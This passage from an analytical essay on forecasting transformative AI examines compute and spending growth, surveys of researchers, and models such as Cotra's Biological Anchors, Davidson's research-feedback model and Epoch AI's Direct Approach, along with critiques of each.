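The skeptic in Patel's 2023 debate was much more pessimistic. He assumed that training an AI able to write scientific papers would take 10³⁵ FLOP and concluded that developers had five orders of magnitude too little data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run that large needs almost 600 quadrillion tokens. His estimate of the shortfall is about right relative to the few trillion tokens of good text that developers were using then, but the shortfall is only three orders of magnitude relative to the whole indexed web.

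Since then, the supply of human text has grown about as slowly as the skeptic expected, and developers have found nowhere near 100,000 times more of it. Progress continued anyway, because they put more compute into RL, longer reasoning and data written by models, and because they were still far below 10³⁵ FLOP. Grok 4 used about a 200-millionth of that. The debate's central question, whether scaling will fail for lack of data before it produces a system able to do research, is still open. The answer depends far more on whether 10³⁵ FLOP is the right requirement than on how much text the web contains.

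### Why growth should slow near the end of the decade

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year while new chip capacity grows 2.5-fold. Developers have covered the gap with longer training runs and by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and neither can go on for long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share is 20 percent and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five, and from then on their compute can't grow much faster than the world's.

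The industry's growth depends mostly on spending. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent from 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026), and Amazon and Google later raised their plans. The table shows what continued growth from $725 billion would mean if world output stayed at its present size of roughly $110 trillion.

| Year | Spending if it doubles yearly | Share of world output | Spending if it grows 70% yearly | Share of world output |
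|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.7% | $0.7 trillion | 0.7% |
| 2027 | $1.5 trillion | 1.3% | $1.2 trillion | 1.1% |
| 2028 | $2.9 trillion | 2.6% | $2.1 trillion | 1.9% |
| 2029 | $5.8 trillion | 5.3% | $3.6 trillion | 3.2% |
| 2030 | $11.6 trillion | 10.5% | $6.1 trillion | 5.5% |

Two more doublings look plausible and would bring total spending for 2026 to 2028 to about $5 trillion. If the equipment lasts five years, its owners have to recover about $1 trillion a year, before electricity and interest. Press reports from August 2026 put annualized revenue above $65 billion at Anthropic and $40 billion at OpenAI. Income on that scale would have to grow about tenfold to reach that amount, as Anthropic's revenue did in 2025, although advertising and ordinary cloud services will pay for some of the spending.

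A third doubling would raise the amount to be recovered to more than $2 trillion a year. That is between 3 and 4 percent of what the world pays for labor, so AI would have to be doing a noticeable share of paid work by then. A fourth doubling would take a tenth of world output, so a forecaster who includes it is already assuming the economic transformation whose date they are trying to estimate.

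Even doubling the budget every year wouldn't keep training compute growing fivefold annually. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power every year, a doubled budget buys 2.8 times as much new compute as the year before.

Nesov makes the same argument about individual training systems. The system used for GPT-4 had about 24,000 chips in 2022. He expected the largest system in 2026 to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips and 160 times the computing power, which is growth of 3.55-fold a year. The cost was rising 2.35-fold a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to about $25 billion in 2026. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he called borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had already become a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop growing, computing power would grow only as fast as the amount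 each dollar buys, about 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold would take until about 2050.

So far, the buildout has at least kept up with the first half of this forecast. Nesov's 2026 system would have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and by November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the largest known data center had 1.5 million.

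Readers of Nesov's post disputed how sharp the slowdown would be. One started from the supply of chips instead of their price and expected production to grow 1.3-fold a year and chip performance 1.2-fold. Together these give 1.56-fold growth a year, so the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years instead of 22. Chipmakers might also have to cut their large profit margins if demand stopped growing. Nesov replied that this would happen only once and save less than three years.

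The more important reply is that budgets may keep growing. Nesov wrote in 2025, before Anthropic's revenue rose from about $9 billion a year to more than $47 billion in five months. Epoch AI argues that such growth lets developers commit to larger purchases and gives lenders more reason to finance them. Broadcom and two investment firms already describe the TPU deal as the first in a program to support more than 20 GW of compute through 2028. This makes a $140 billion training system in 2028 much more plausible, and perhaps a larger one in 2029. But there is still a ceiling, and at 2.35-fold growth a year, even tripling what investors will pay postpones the slowdown by only about 16 months. To postpone it much further, AI would have to make the whole economy grow faster.

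When spending levels off, compute will keep growing, because each year's purchases add to the chips already installed. Suppose yearly additions have been growing 2.5-fold and spending then stays flat while chips improve 1.4-fold a year. If no chips wore out, the world's stock of compute would still grow about 1.8-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second, before settling toward 1.4. Developers could also combine more of their existing chips in a single run. A slowdown that began in 2028 or 2029 would therefore need a few years to take full effect, and forecasts that give transformative AI a high chance of arriving around 2030 depend heavily on compute growth in those years.

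## What surveys and expert panels say

Forecasters can project how much compute developers will have in 2030 without knowing whether existing methods would turn it into transformative AI. Several surveys have asked researchers what they think. The answers show how informed opinion is divided, but the majority can be wrong. As Transformer recounts, the field had turned from networks of artificial neurons to hand-written rules by 1971, so a survey then would probably have favored hand-written rules, which later lost out to neural networks.

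### Whether scaling is enough

In the spring of 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models. It analyzed 327 responses from researchers who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues, about 5 percent of those who qualified.

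In a survey of NLP researchers, only 17 percent of those who took a side agreed that, given the compute and data that could exist this century, "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to solve "any important real-world problem or application in NLP". On average, respondents guessed that 47 percent of their colleagues would agree. This was the survey's largest gap between what researchers believed and what they thought their colleagues believed.

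Michael and colleagues suggest that the public discussion of scaling did not reflect what the field thought. That is probably right, but the 47 percent figure is hard to interpret. Respondents picked one of five ranges, such as 0–20 or 20–40 percent, and the average uses the midpoint of each chosen range. If everyone had picked at random, the average would have been about 50 percent. The guesses varied a lot, so the figure may partly reflect that researchers didn't know what their colleagues thought.

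The wording also helps explain why so few agreed, since anyone who could think of one important problem that scaling wouldn't solve had to disagree. The same people were much more open to weaker claims. About 57 percent thought that recent large models were significant steps toward AGI, and 73 percent found it plausible that automation by AI would change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Still, contrary to what Sutton's lesson predicts, about half thought that some important problems would require structures taken from linguistic theory, and about half said the same of strong assumptions designed by experts.

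The sample was skewed too. Americans made up 58 percent of respondents but 35 percent of the membership of the field's main association, and many people heard about the survey on Twitter. The skew matters a great deal on some questions. In the United States, 61 percent of respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, compared with 31 percent in Europe. A more representative sample might have produced a figure other than 17 percent, but probably nowhere near half.

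The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people, two thirds of them academics, for a report on the future of AI research. Respondents rated how likely it was that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI, and 76 percent chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

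This is the most quoted survey result on scaling, and people often read too much into it. *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, an article by zohaibahd on the technology site TechSpot, described the question as one about adding computing power and data to current models. The phrase "current approaches" is broader than that, and respondents had to decide for themselves what it covered. AAAI did the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. A researcher who thought that AGI would need much more RL and longer reasoning could have answered either way. The compute-centric hypothesis also allows for gradual improvements in method, so someone could accept it and still doubt that the approaches of 2024 would scale to AGI.

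"Unlikely" is also vague. One person might use it for a 5 percent chance and another for 30 percent. A 30 percent chance that scaling alone produces AGI would matter a great deal.

AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55 percent chose reasoning and 31 percent chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in a physical environment), and the report warns about self-selection in the embodied AI results. If the AGI questions worked the same way, the 76 percent figure describes only the respondents who chose to answer them, although news stories implied that it described all 475.

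AAAI's respondents were also unusually favorable to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 percent thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. That estimate now looks high, given how much language models have improved at hard mathematics by reasoning mostly in ordinary text.

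According to The Decoder, AAAI's panel of 24 researchers found that current systems struggle with long-term planning, can't learn continuously, have no structured memory of past events, and reason poorly about causes. Two of these weaknesses, in continual learning and memory, are the same obstacles to learning on the job that Patel's skeptic and Sutton describe. Developers can test whether more compute reduces these weaknesses, so they are more useful to a forecaster than the percentage of researchers who find AGI unlikely.

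### When researchers expect AGI

Other surveys ask when advanced AI will arrive but not how it will be developed. The best known is AI Impacts' 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 machine learning researchers. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the respondents gave a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. The term means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

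The same survey also asked when machines would be able to fully automate every occupation. The 50 percent date was 2116, 69 years after the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply. The two dates should be close, because machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. A forecaster who quotes either date as "what experts think" is relying heavily on how AI Impacts phrased the question.

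The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its own panel in April and May 2026 and published the results as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI only about a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80 percent).

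The institute's definition requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system as good as an average professional in most of those occupations would not meet this definition, but it could still transform the economy, so the panel's dates are compatible with transformative AI arriving considerably earlier.

### How accurate such forecasts have been

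Researchers can already check shorter-term forecasts made by the same kinds of people who make forecasts for 2050. Based on recent benchmark results, the Forecasting Research Institute has concluded that its median expert is probably underestimating AI progress by a substantial margin.

Epoch AI scored forecasts for 2025 from a different group, 421 people who had answered an online survey. They were mostly junior and expected AI to advance quickly. Half of them thought high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2030.

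| Measure | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
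| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

On benchmarks, the median forecast was almost exactly right twice, too low twice and too high once. So forecasters don't always underestimate progress, and how much they do seems to depend on who is asked. The respondents to this survey were about as optimistic about AI's capabilities as any group, which makes their large misses on Cybench and OSWorld more surprising.

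Respondents did worst on revenue, which they underestimated. The starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, threefold growth, the top of the range many respondents assumed, would have produced only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 percent did.

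The 2050 median may be too late, but we can't conclude that just because the panel behind it underestimated benchmark progress. Erdil expects AGI to take decades, and Epoch AI explains that people can hold such a view because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. In the 2025 survey, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. A year of benchmark results therefore couldn't show which group was right about timelines. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness, and it grew faster than expected.

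### The AI100 panel

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report came out on November 10, 2026. According to the summary in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021 but judges that scaling is running into limits on data and compute. The panel therefore sees the frontier moving toward reasoning and inference compute.

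Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the panel thinks new, high-quality data are running short and compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects progress to come more now from better algorithms, smaller models, and longer reasoning.

The judgment about data fits the estimates of how much text is left and the finding in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that synthetic data still can't replace real data in pre-training. The judgment about cost is harder to assess. The panel points out that AI's economic effects don't yet show up in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, and concludes that "AI is not yet paying its way". If that continued, investors would eventually stop funding larger training runs. So far they have kept funding them, and the same AI Index chapter finds that training compute has continued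 to rise. Local opposition may be as much of a problem as cost. Constantin reports that American voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures a week before the study came out.

Even if the panel is right, its conclusion weakens the compute-centric hypothesis less than Constantin's headline suggests, because longer reasoning uses compute and better algorithms count toward effective compute. The panel would contradict the hypothesis only if it thought the new phase needed ideas unlike today's, or that progress would slow once pre-training did. But in its last finding, the panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects the next five to be just as surprising if that pace continues. *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) from Stanford HAI, which runs AI100, also concludes that AI capability is not plateauing.

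The AI100 and AAAI panels overlapped, so their findings aren't independent. Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the AI100 panel, was also on AAAI's, and Peter Norvig, another AI100 member, contributed to AAAI's chapter on AGI. The AI100 panel also included Sara Hooker, whose skepticism about scaling was already well known. It had only 12 members, so a different choice of two or three people could have changed the emphasis. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which draws on a much larger group of experts, treats everything from a plateau to rapid acceleration as possible and doesn't choose between these outcomes.

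### Sutskever, LeCun and the case for continuing

Sutskever said the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", according to Transformer. The phrase "age of research" is often quoted without the rest, as a verdict against compute. He told Patel in November 2025 that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything, and that today's models generalize dramatically worse than people do. So he accepts that compute drove progress from 2020 to 2025 and will still be necessary, but he rejects the claim that compute and data will be enough without new ideas.

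The Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising at about the same rate since 2025, when Sutskever says the age of scaling ended. The rise may have come from research rather than scaling, so it doesn't refute his claim.

Yann LeCun, who left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025, rejects language models more completely. Before leaving, he said that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling them up. His alternative, JEPA, compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts how that summary will change, whereas a language model predicts the exact next token and an image generator predicts individual pixels. JEPA can therefore leave out details that don't matter, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. LeCun wants to combine it with a system that acts, observes the results and learns from them. A robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, moved objects it had never seen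 before on command.

The underlying complaint is that current systems need far too much experience. A writer for Transformer passed a driving test after about 50 hours of supervised practice. Waymo's self-driving cars, which do learn from experience, have driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have had over 100,000 times as much practice on real roads. The comparison leaves out the years a teenager has already spent learning how objects and people move, and whatever evolution supplied, but those are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

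Both men are also using these views to raise money. LeCun founded AMI Labs to build such systems, and Sutskever runs his own research company.

Transformer itself concludes that scaling still works so well that there is little hard evidence it will stop soon, and that skeptics mostly have a hunch that such a crude method couldn't produce superintelligence. The argument about experience is more than a hunch, because people can measure how much practice a system needs. But needing 100,000 times as much practice as a person is a barrier only when developers can't supply it. Practice is easy to generate in large amounts in mathematics and programming, so language models might match or exceed human ability there before any alternative is ready. The skeptics' case is much stronger for work like running a company, which nobody can simulate well.

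## Forecasting models that turn compute into a date

Compute-centric models calculate a date for transformative AI from estimates of how much compute it requires and how fast developers are approaching that amount, whereas survey respondents name a date directly.

The approach is older than deep learning. The statistician I. J. Good based a forecast on hardware in 1970. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with his estimate of how many operations a second the brain performs, and predicted human-level machines by 2010. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. His method counts the computation needed to run a mind but not to produce one. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about ten years to do as many as were used to train GPT-3, so a computer can match the brain's speed long before anyone can afford to train a human-level program to run on it.

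### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), usually called Biological Anchors or Bio Anchors, asks about training instead. Cotra wanted to know how much compute developers would need to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Nobody could measure that, so she used six comparisons, most of them biological, and gave each a weight:

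| Anchor | Where the requirement comes from | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network about as fast as the brain, with seconds or minutes of thinking per data point | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with hours or days per data point | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with months or years per data point | 15% |
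| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first ones evolved | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than evolution used | 10% |

The lifetime anchor gives the smallest compute estimate. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 30 years (10⁹ seconds) does 10²⁴ operations, only three times GPT-3's training compute. Developers were about to pass that level and nothing transformative seemed close, which is a good reason for the anchor's low weight.

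The evolution anchor is the largest. If all the animals alive at one time do about 10²⁵ operations a second, most of them in nematode worms, a billion years of evolution takes roughly 10⁴¹ operations. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives 10⁴⁵, but the anchor has a weight of 10 percent, so the difference hardly affects the median.

The neural network anchors have 65 percent of the weight. Their training requirement is the compute for one second of the network's thinking, times the seconds of thinking per data point (the horizon), times the number of data points. Suppose the network uses 10¹⁶ FLOP a second and needs 10¹³ data points. With a horizon of ten seconds, training takes 10³⁰ FLOP. With a horizon of a month, it takes about 3 × 10³⁵. The horizon is long when a model has to do a lot of work before it gets feedback on the result, as it would in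 running a company. The requirement is therefore more than five OOMs higher if AI has to learn such work from month-long examples than if it can learn it from ten-second ones.

Cotra's combined distribution has a median of roughly 10³⁵ FLOP. To turn this into a date, she used three growth assumptions, which Davidson explains in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). The compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, and better algorithms double effective compute at the same rate. Spending on the largest training run climbs quickly to about $200 billion and then grows 3 percent a year, like the world economy.

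Once spending levels off, the product of these terms grows only about 1.8-fold a year, so each further order of magnitude takes four years. This slow growth explains the late dates in Bio Anchors, which gives 2050 for a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and 2062 for 10³⁹. Cotra's overall median was about 2050.

### Davidson's research loop

In Cotra's model, AI does not affect the growth terms until it is transformative. Davidson, who was also at Open Philanthropy, thought weaker systems would speed up the research leading to stronger ones, and built a model of that feedback.

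He forecasts AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks. "Readily" means that using AI would be profitable and that organizations could adapt their work to it within a year if they made it a priority. His best guess is that training such AI would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. For AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, his best guess is four orders of magnitude less, or 10³² FLOP, though he thinks anything from one to eight orders of magnitude less is possible.

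The evidence for the four-OOM gap is weak, as Davidson admits. People with 10 percent larger brains score about five IQ points higher. Davidson "heroically" extrapolates this to a brain ten times larger, which would score 120 points higher, and he thinks that would cover the gap. A model ten times larger takes about 100 times the training compute, so this suggests two OOMs. GPT-3 took about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that AI might need two more jumps of that size to cross the gap, which suggests five OOMs. If the hardest tasks require month-long training examples and the easier ones don't, the gap is wider still.

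The model moves forward in small steps of time and repeats this calculation at each one:

1. Multiply algorithmic efficiency, compute per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Convert that into the share of tasks AI can automate.
3. Add AI's work to human research on algorithms and chips, and to economic output, which pays for larger training runs.
4. Use the faster research and higher spending to update the three quantities in step 1.

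The effect of partial automation depends on how much the remaining human tasks limit output. If AI automates a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − x). AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did. Davidson's best guess is that unlimited AI labor would multiply output by 1/(1 − x)³ in total. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between two and eight, and automating a fifth multiplies it by between 1.25 and about two. He applies the same reasoning to research, but limits the gains because AI labor can't replace some machines and experiments.

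With Davidson's best-guess settings, crossing the four-OOM gap takes about 12 years without help from AI and about five with it. He ran 10,000 simulations with varied settings, drawing the training requirement from Cotra's distribution. He raised that distribution by one OOM because automating every cognitive task is more demanding than being transformative. The median date for full automation was 2043, compared with 2053 in Bio Anchors. Full automation came before 2030 in about a tenth of the simulations and after 2070 in about a fifth.

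Most of the acceleration comes shortly before full automation. In the median simulation, the doubling time for algorithmic efficiency is 2.9 years a decade before full automation, 1.2 years two years before, and ten weeks one year before.

If full automation takes 10³⁶ FLOP either way, a wider gap makes it arrive earlier in this model, because AI becomes useful with less compute and so starts helping with research sooner. The reasoning is sound, but the code exaggerates the effect because it uses the width of the gap to draw the rest of the curve. If a forecaster raises the requirement for full automation to 10³⁹ FLOP and leaves the 20 percent level at 10³², the code lowers the requirement for 5 percent automation from about 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It should not, since learning that the hardest tasks are harder than expected is no reason to think the easy ones are easier. Investors in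 the model realize AI's potential when it can automate 6 percent of tasks, so the change also makes them realize it about two and a half years earlier.

Davidson also leaves out training data and practice environments, and a shortage of either could hold AI back even when compute is sufficient.

### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu in 2023, estimates the compute needed for transformative AI from scaling laws instead of biology. It estimates how low a model's loss must be before a judge can't tell the model's writing from a person's. If nobody could distinguish a model's scientific papers from those of a good researcher, the model could presumably do that part of a researcher's job.

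The connection with loss is exact for an ideal judge. When the judge reads human text, each token provides, on average, some evidence that a person wrote it and not the model. That average, measured in nats, equals the model's reducible loss. Three nats correspond to odds of 20 to 1. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.16 nats per token, so the judge would need about 20 tokens to reach those odds.

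Suppose a model has to stay below those odds for a whole paper of 10,000 tokens. Its reducible loss must fall to 0.0003 nats, about 500 times lower than Chinchilla's. Each halving of that loss takes 49 times the compute, so training the model would require roughly 10³⁹ FLOP. But human judges miss most of the evidence, and if they notice only a tenth of it, the requirement drops to about 2 × 10³³ FLOP. These inputs are illustrative, not Epoch AI's, but with them a tenfold change in the rough guess of how much judges notice changes the requirement by more than five OOMs, as much as the choice of horizon does in Bio Anchors.

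The Direct Approach is better suited to finding an upper limit than a best guess, because a model can do valuable work in a style that anyone would recognize as a machine's. Even the upper limit depends on the scaling curve continuing down to the true unpredictability of human text. If the curve leveled off 0.001 nats above it, an ideal judge could identify the model within 3,000 tokens, no matter how much compute was used to train it. The uncertainty in the fitted irreducible loss is about 30 times larger than that 0.001-nat gap.

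### The formula and some dates

If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the waiting time is

years = log₁₀(requirement / current effective compute) / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

The top of the fraction is the number of OOMs still to go, and the bottom is the number gained each year. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, so a requirement of 10³⁶ was 12.5 OOMs away. Covering that distance takes 22.5 years at 3.6-fold annual growth (0.56 OOMs) and 12 years at 10.7-fold growth (1.03 OOMs). Alexander attributes the lower rate to Cotra and Davidson's forecasts and the higher one to Epoch AI's later data.

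The table counts from mid-2020. The last column assumes that spending levels off in mid-2028, slowing growth to 4.2-fold a year, the product of a 1.4-fold annual improvement in compute per dollar and a threefold annual improvement in algorithms.

| Requirement (FLOP, 2020 methods) | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year | 10.7-fold, then 4.2-fold from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁹ | 2031 | 2026 | 2026 |
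| 10³³ | 2037 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 10³⁶ | 2043 | 2032 | 2035 |
| 10³⁹ | 2048 | 2035 | 2040 |

The formula leaves out Davidson's research loop, which would bring the later dates forward. Except in the last column, it also leaves out the slowdown in spending that both he and Cotra expected. Without that slowdown, constant 3.6-fold growth reaches 10³⁶ FLOP seven years earlier than Bio Anchors does.

The first row comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, whose median requirement was 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. In 2023 he put it into Davidson's model with a gap of two orders of magnitude and better returns to software research, and got full automation in mid-2028. But at the faster growth rate, developers would have reached his requirement in about April 2026. A rough check with Grok 4 gives a similar date. Its training used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, which is equivalent to about 10²⁹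 FLOP with 2020 methods if algorithms had improved threefold a year since then. A training run of the same size a year later would have been equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁹.

No system in 2026 can do all the cognitive work of human professionals. The requirement may be higher than 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or effective compute may have grown more slowly than the formula assumes. Developers may also need time to turn a large enough training run into such a system, and Cotra's definition of the requirement allows researchers a few years to experiment with that much compute.

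This is weaker evidence against Kokotajlo's view than it may seem, because his figure was the median of a distribution. If developers have passed it without building AGI, that rules out the lower half, and the old 75th percentile becomes the new median. For a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of two OOMs, the new median is only 1.35 OOMs higher, or about 16 months later at 10.7-fold annual growth. A forecaster can therefore keep expecting AGI soon for several years after developers pass the level that first seemed most likely. Each revision is reasonable, but after several, the original estimate deserves little credit.

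### Checking the growth rates

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander uses this comparison to explain why dates around 2050 now look too late. He writes that physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold, or about 10.7-fold combined. Cotra and Davidson had predicted spending and compute per dollar fairly well, but they expected algorithms to improve only 1.3-fold a year, which Alexander concludes was by far the largest error.

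Crox's 3.6-fold total for Cotra and Davidson doesn't describe either model very well. In Cotra's model, growth falls to about half that once spending levels off. For the online version of Davidson's model, Crox gives about 2.5-fold a year, compared with 12-fold in the Epoch AI data. Davidson's settings support the 2.5-fold figure. Before investors realize AI's potential, world output grows 3 percent a year, the share of it spent on chips grows 19 percent, and the share of chips in the largest training run grows 55 percent. Together these give 1.9-fold annual growth. Better algorithms multiply that by about 1.25, and better hardware adds a little more.

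Algorithmic progress is the largest source of error in Davidson's model whether one uses Alexander's figures or Crox's, but its share differs. It accounts for about three quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, with Alexander's figures and only slightly more than half with Crox's. The share is lower with Crox's figures because they show that physical compute also grew about twice as fast as the model assumed, as data centers were built out.

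Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the best image classifier of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than one from 2012 to reach the same accuracy. That is a halving every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold progress a year. She assumed a slower rate, a halving every 30 months, because she thought researchers could improve a narrow benchmark faster than something as broad as transformative AI. This adjustment caused a bit under a third of her error in algorithmic progress. The rest came from relying on image classifiers, which had improved more slowly than language models later would.

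The corrected rate is uncertain too. The 95 percent interval in Ho and colleagues' study of language models corresponds to algorithmic progress of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year. If physical compute also grows 3.6-fold a year, 10³⁶ FLOP would be reached between 2029 and 2036. Multiplying the two rates may also double-count gains that depend on scale.

### How the date became 2030

According to Alexander, Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. In fact Crox changed the training requirement as well, and that change brought the date forward by more than the faster growth did:

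| Settings in Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The 2030 figure is Crox's average over several scenarios, which range from 2026 to 2035. He lowered the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a drop of almost four orders of magnitude. To get the new figure, he assumed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, estimated their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP, and followed Davidson's automation curve up to 100 percent.

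As Crox says, there is little direct evidence for the 2.5 percent. He based it partly on METR's tests, in which AI systems did about as well as human researchers working for a few hours. But a system can do well on self-contained research problems and still automate very little of a researcher's job. In his cautious scenario, Crox assumed 1 percent and a wider gap, which raised the requirement to 10³⁵ FLOP. The corrected date therefore depends on a new guess about the requirement, based on how useful current systems seem. That is a reasonable way to update a forecast, but it doesn't show that Cotra's or Davidson's original requirement was right.

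### Objections to the anchors

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method of Bio Anchors. He didn't trust biological quantities as a guide to AI, and he expected new methods that the model's steady improvement in algorithms would not capture. People learned to build airplanes between 1900 and 1920, for example, but not because engines had reached a level that someone had calculated from birds. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

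Alexander replies that no such break has happened. AI has improved along measurable trends, and even the reasoning models of 2024 changed those trends only modestly. He credits Yudkowsky with expecting AGI earlier than Cotra did, though the reason turned out to be faster progress with known methods. This is a good answer to the prediction of a new paradigm but not to the complaint about biology, because smooth growth in compute is no evidence that human-level AI takes as much compute as a brain-sized network with a certain horizon.

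Cotra's distribution is more defensible as a way to limit the possibilities. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so researchers who know what they are looking for should be able to produce it with less computation. But counting only the computation in nervous systems leaves out the environment that animals learned in and that selected among them, and simulating that environment could take far more computation.

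The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. Alexander countered that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date from them. But the assumption matters a lot for the later dates, because if compute per dollar stopped improving after spending had leveled off, each order of magnitude in the model would take about seven and a half years instead of four. Nostalgebraist also pointed out in passing that Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper about image classifiers. Alexander conceded that this was the right part of the model to question.

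Cotra also used single values for the rates at which algorithms and compute per dollar improve, while she spread her uncertainty about the requirement over many OOMs. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argued in 2022 that this made the model overconfident. Alexander notes that it gave less than a 10 percent chance of transformative AI arriving by the date typically forecast today. Treating the growth rate as uncertain would have spread the dates out in both directions, and testing a range of rates would have shown how much the forecast depended on the input Cotra had studied least.

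### Whether the errors cancel

Alexander also defends the anchors. He says the highest and lowest ones roughly cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

One reply to his retrospective is that canceling errors doesn't help if the method of choosing anchors is unreliable. If a forecaster estimates an unfamiliar quantity by multiplying five independent guesses, each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of less than five. But if one guess has no connection with the truth, the product is unreliable even when the other four are accurate. On this view, an anchor that consists mostly of computation by nematodes suggests that the method, which also produced the middle anchors, has little connection with what it is supposed to estimate.

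Alexander is right that removing about a tenth of the weight from each end of a distribution leaves its median almost unchanged, but as the critics point out, this doesn't show that the median is correct. All the neural network anchors assume a network about as fast as the brain. If that speed is too high by three orders of magnitude, every one of these anchors has the same error, and averaging them won't remove it.

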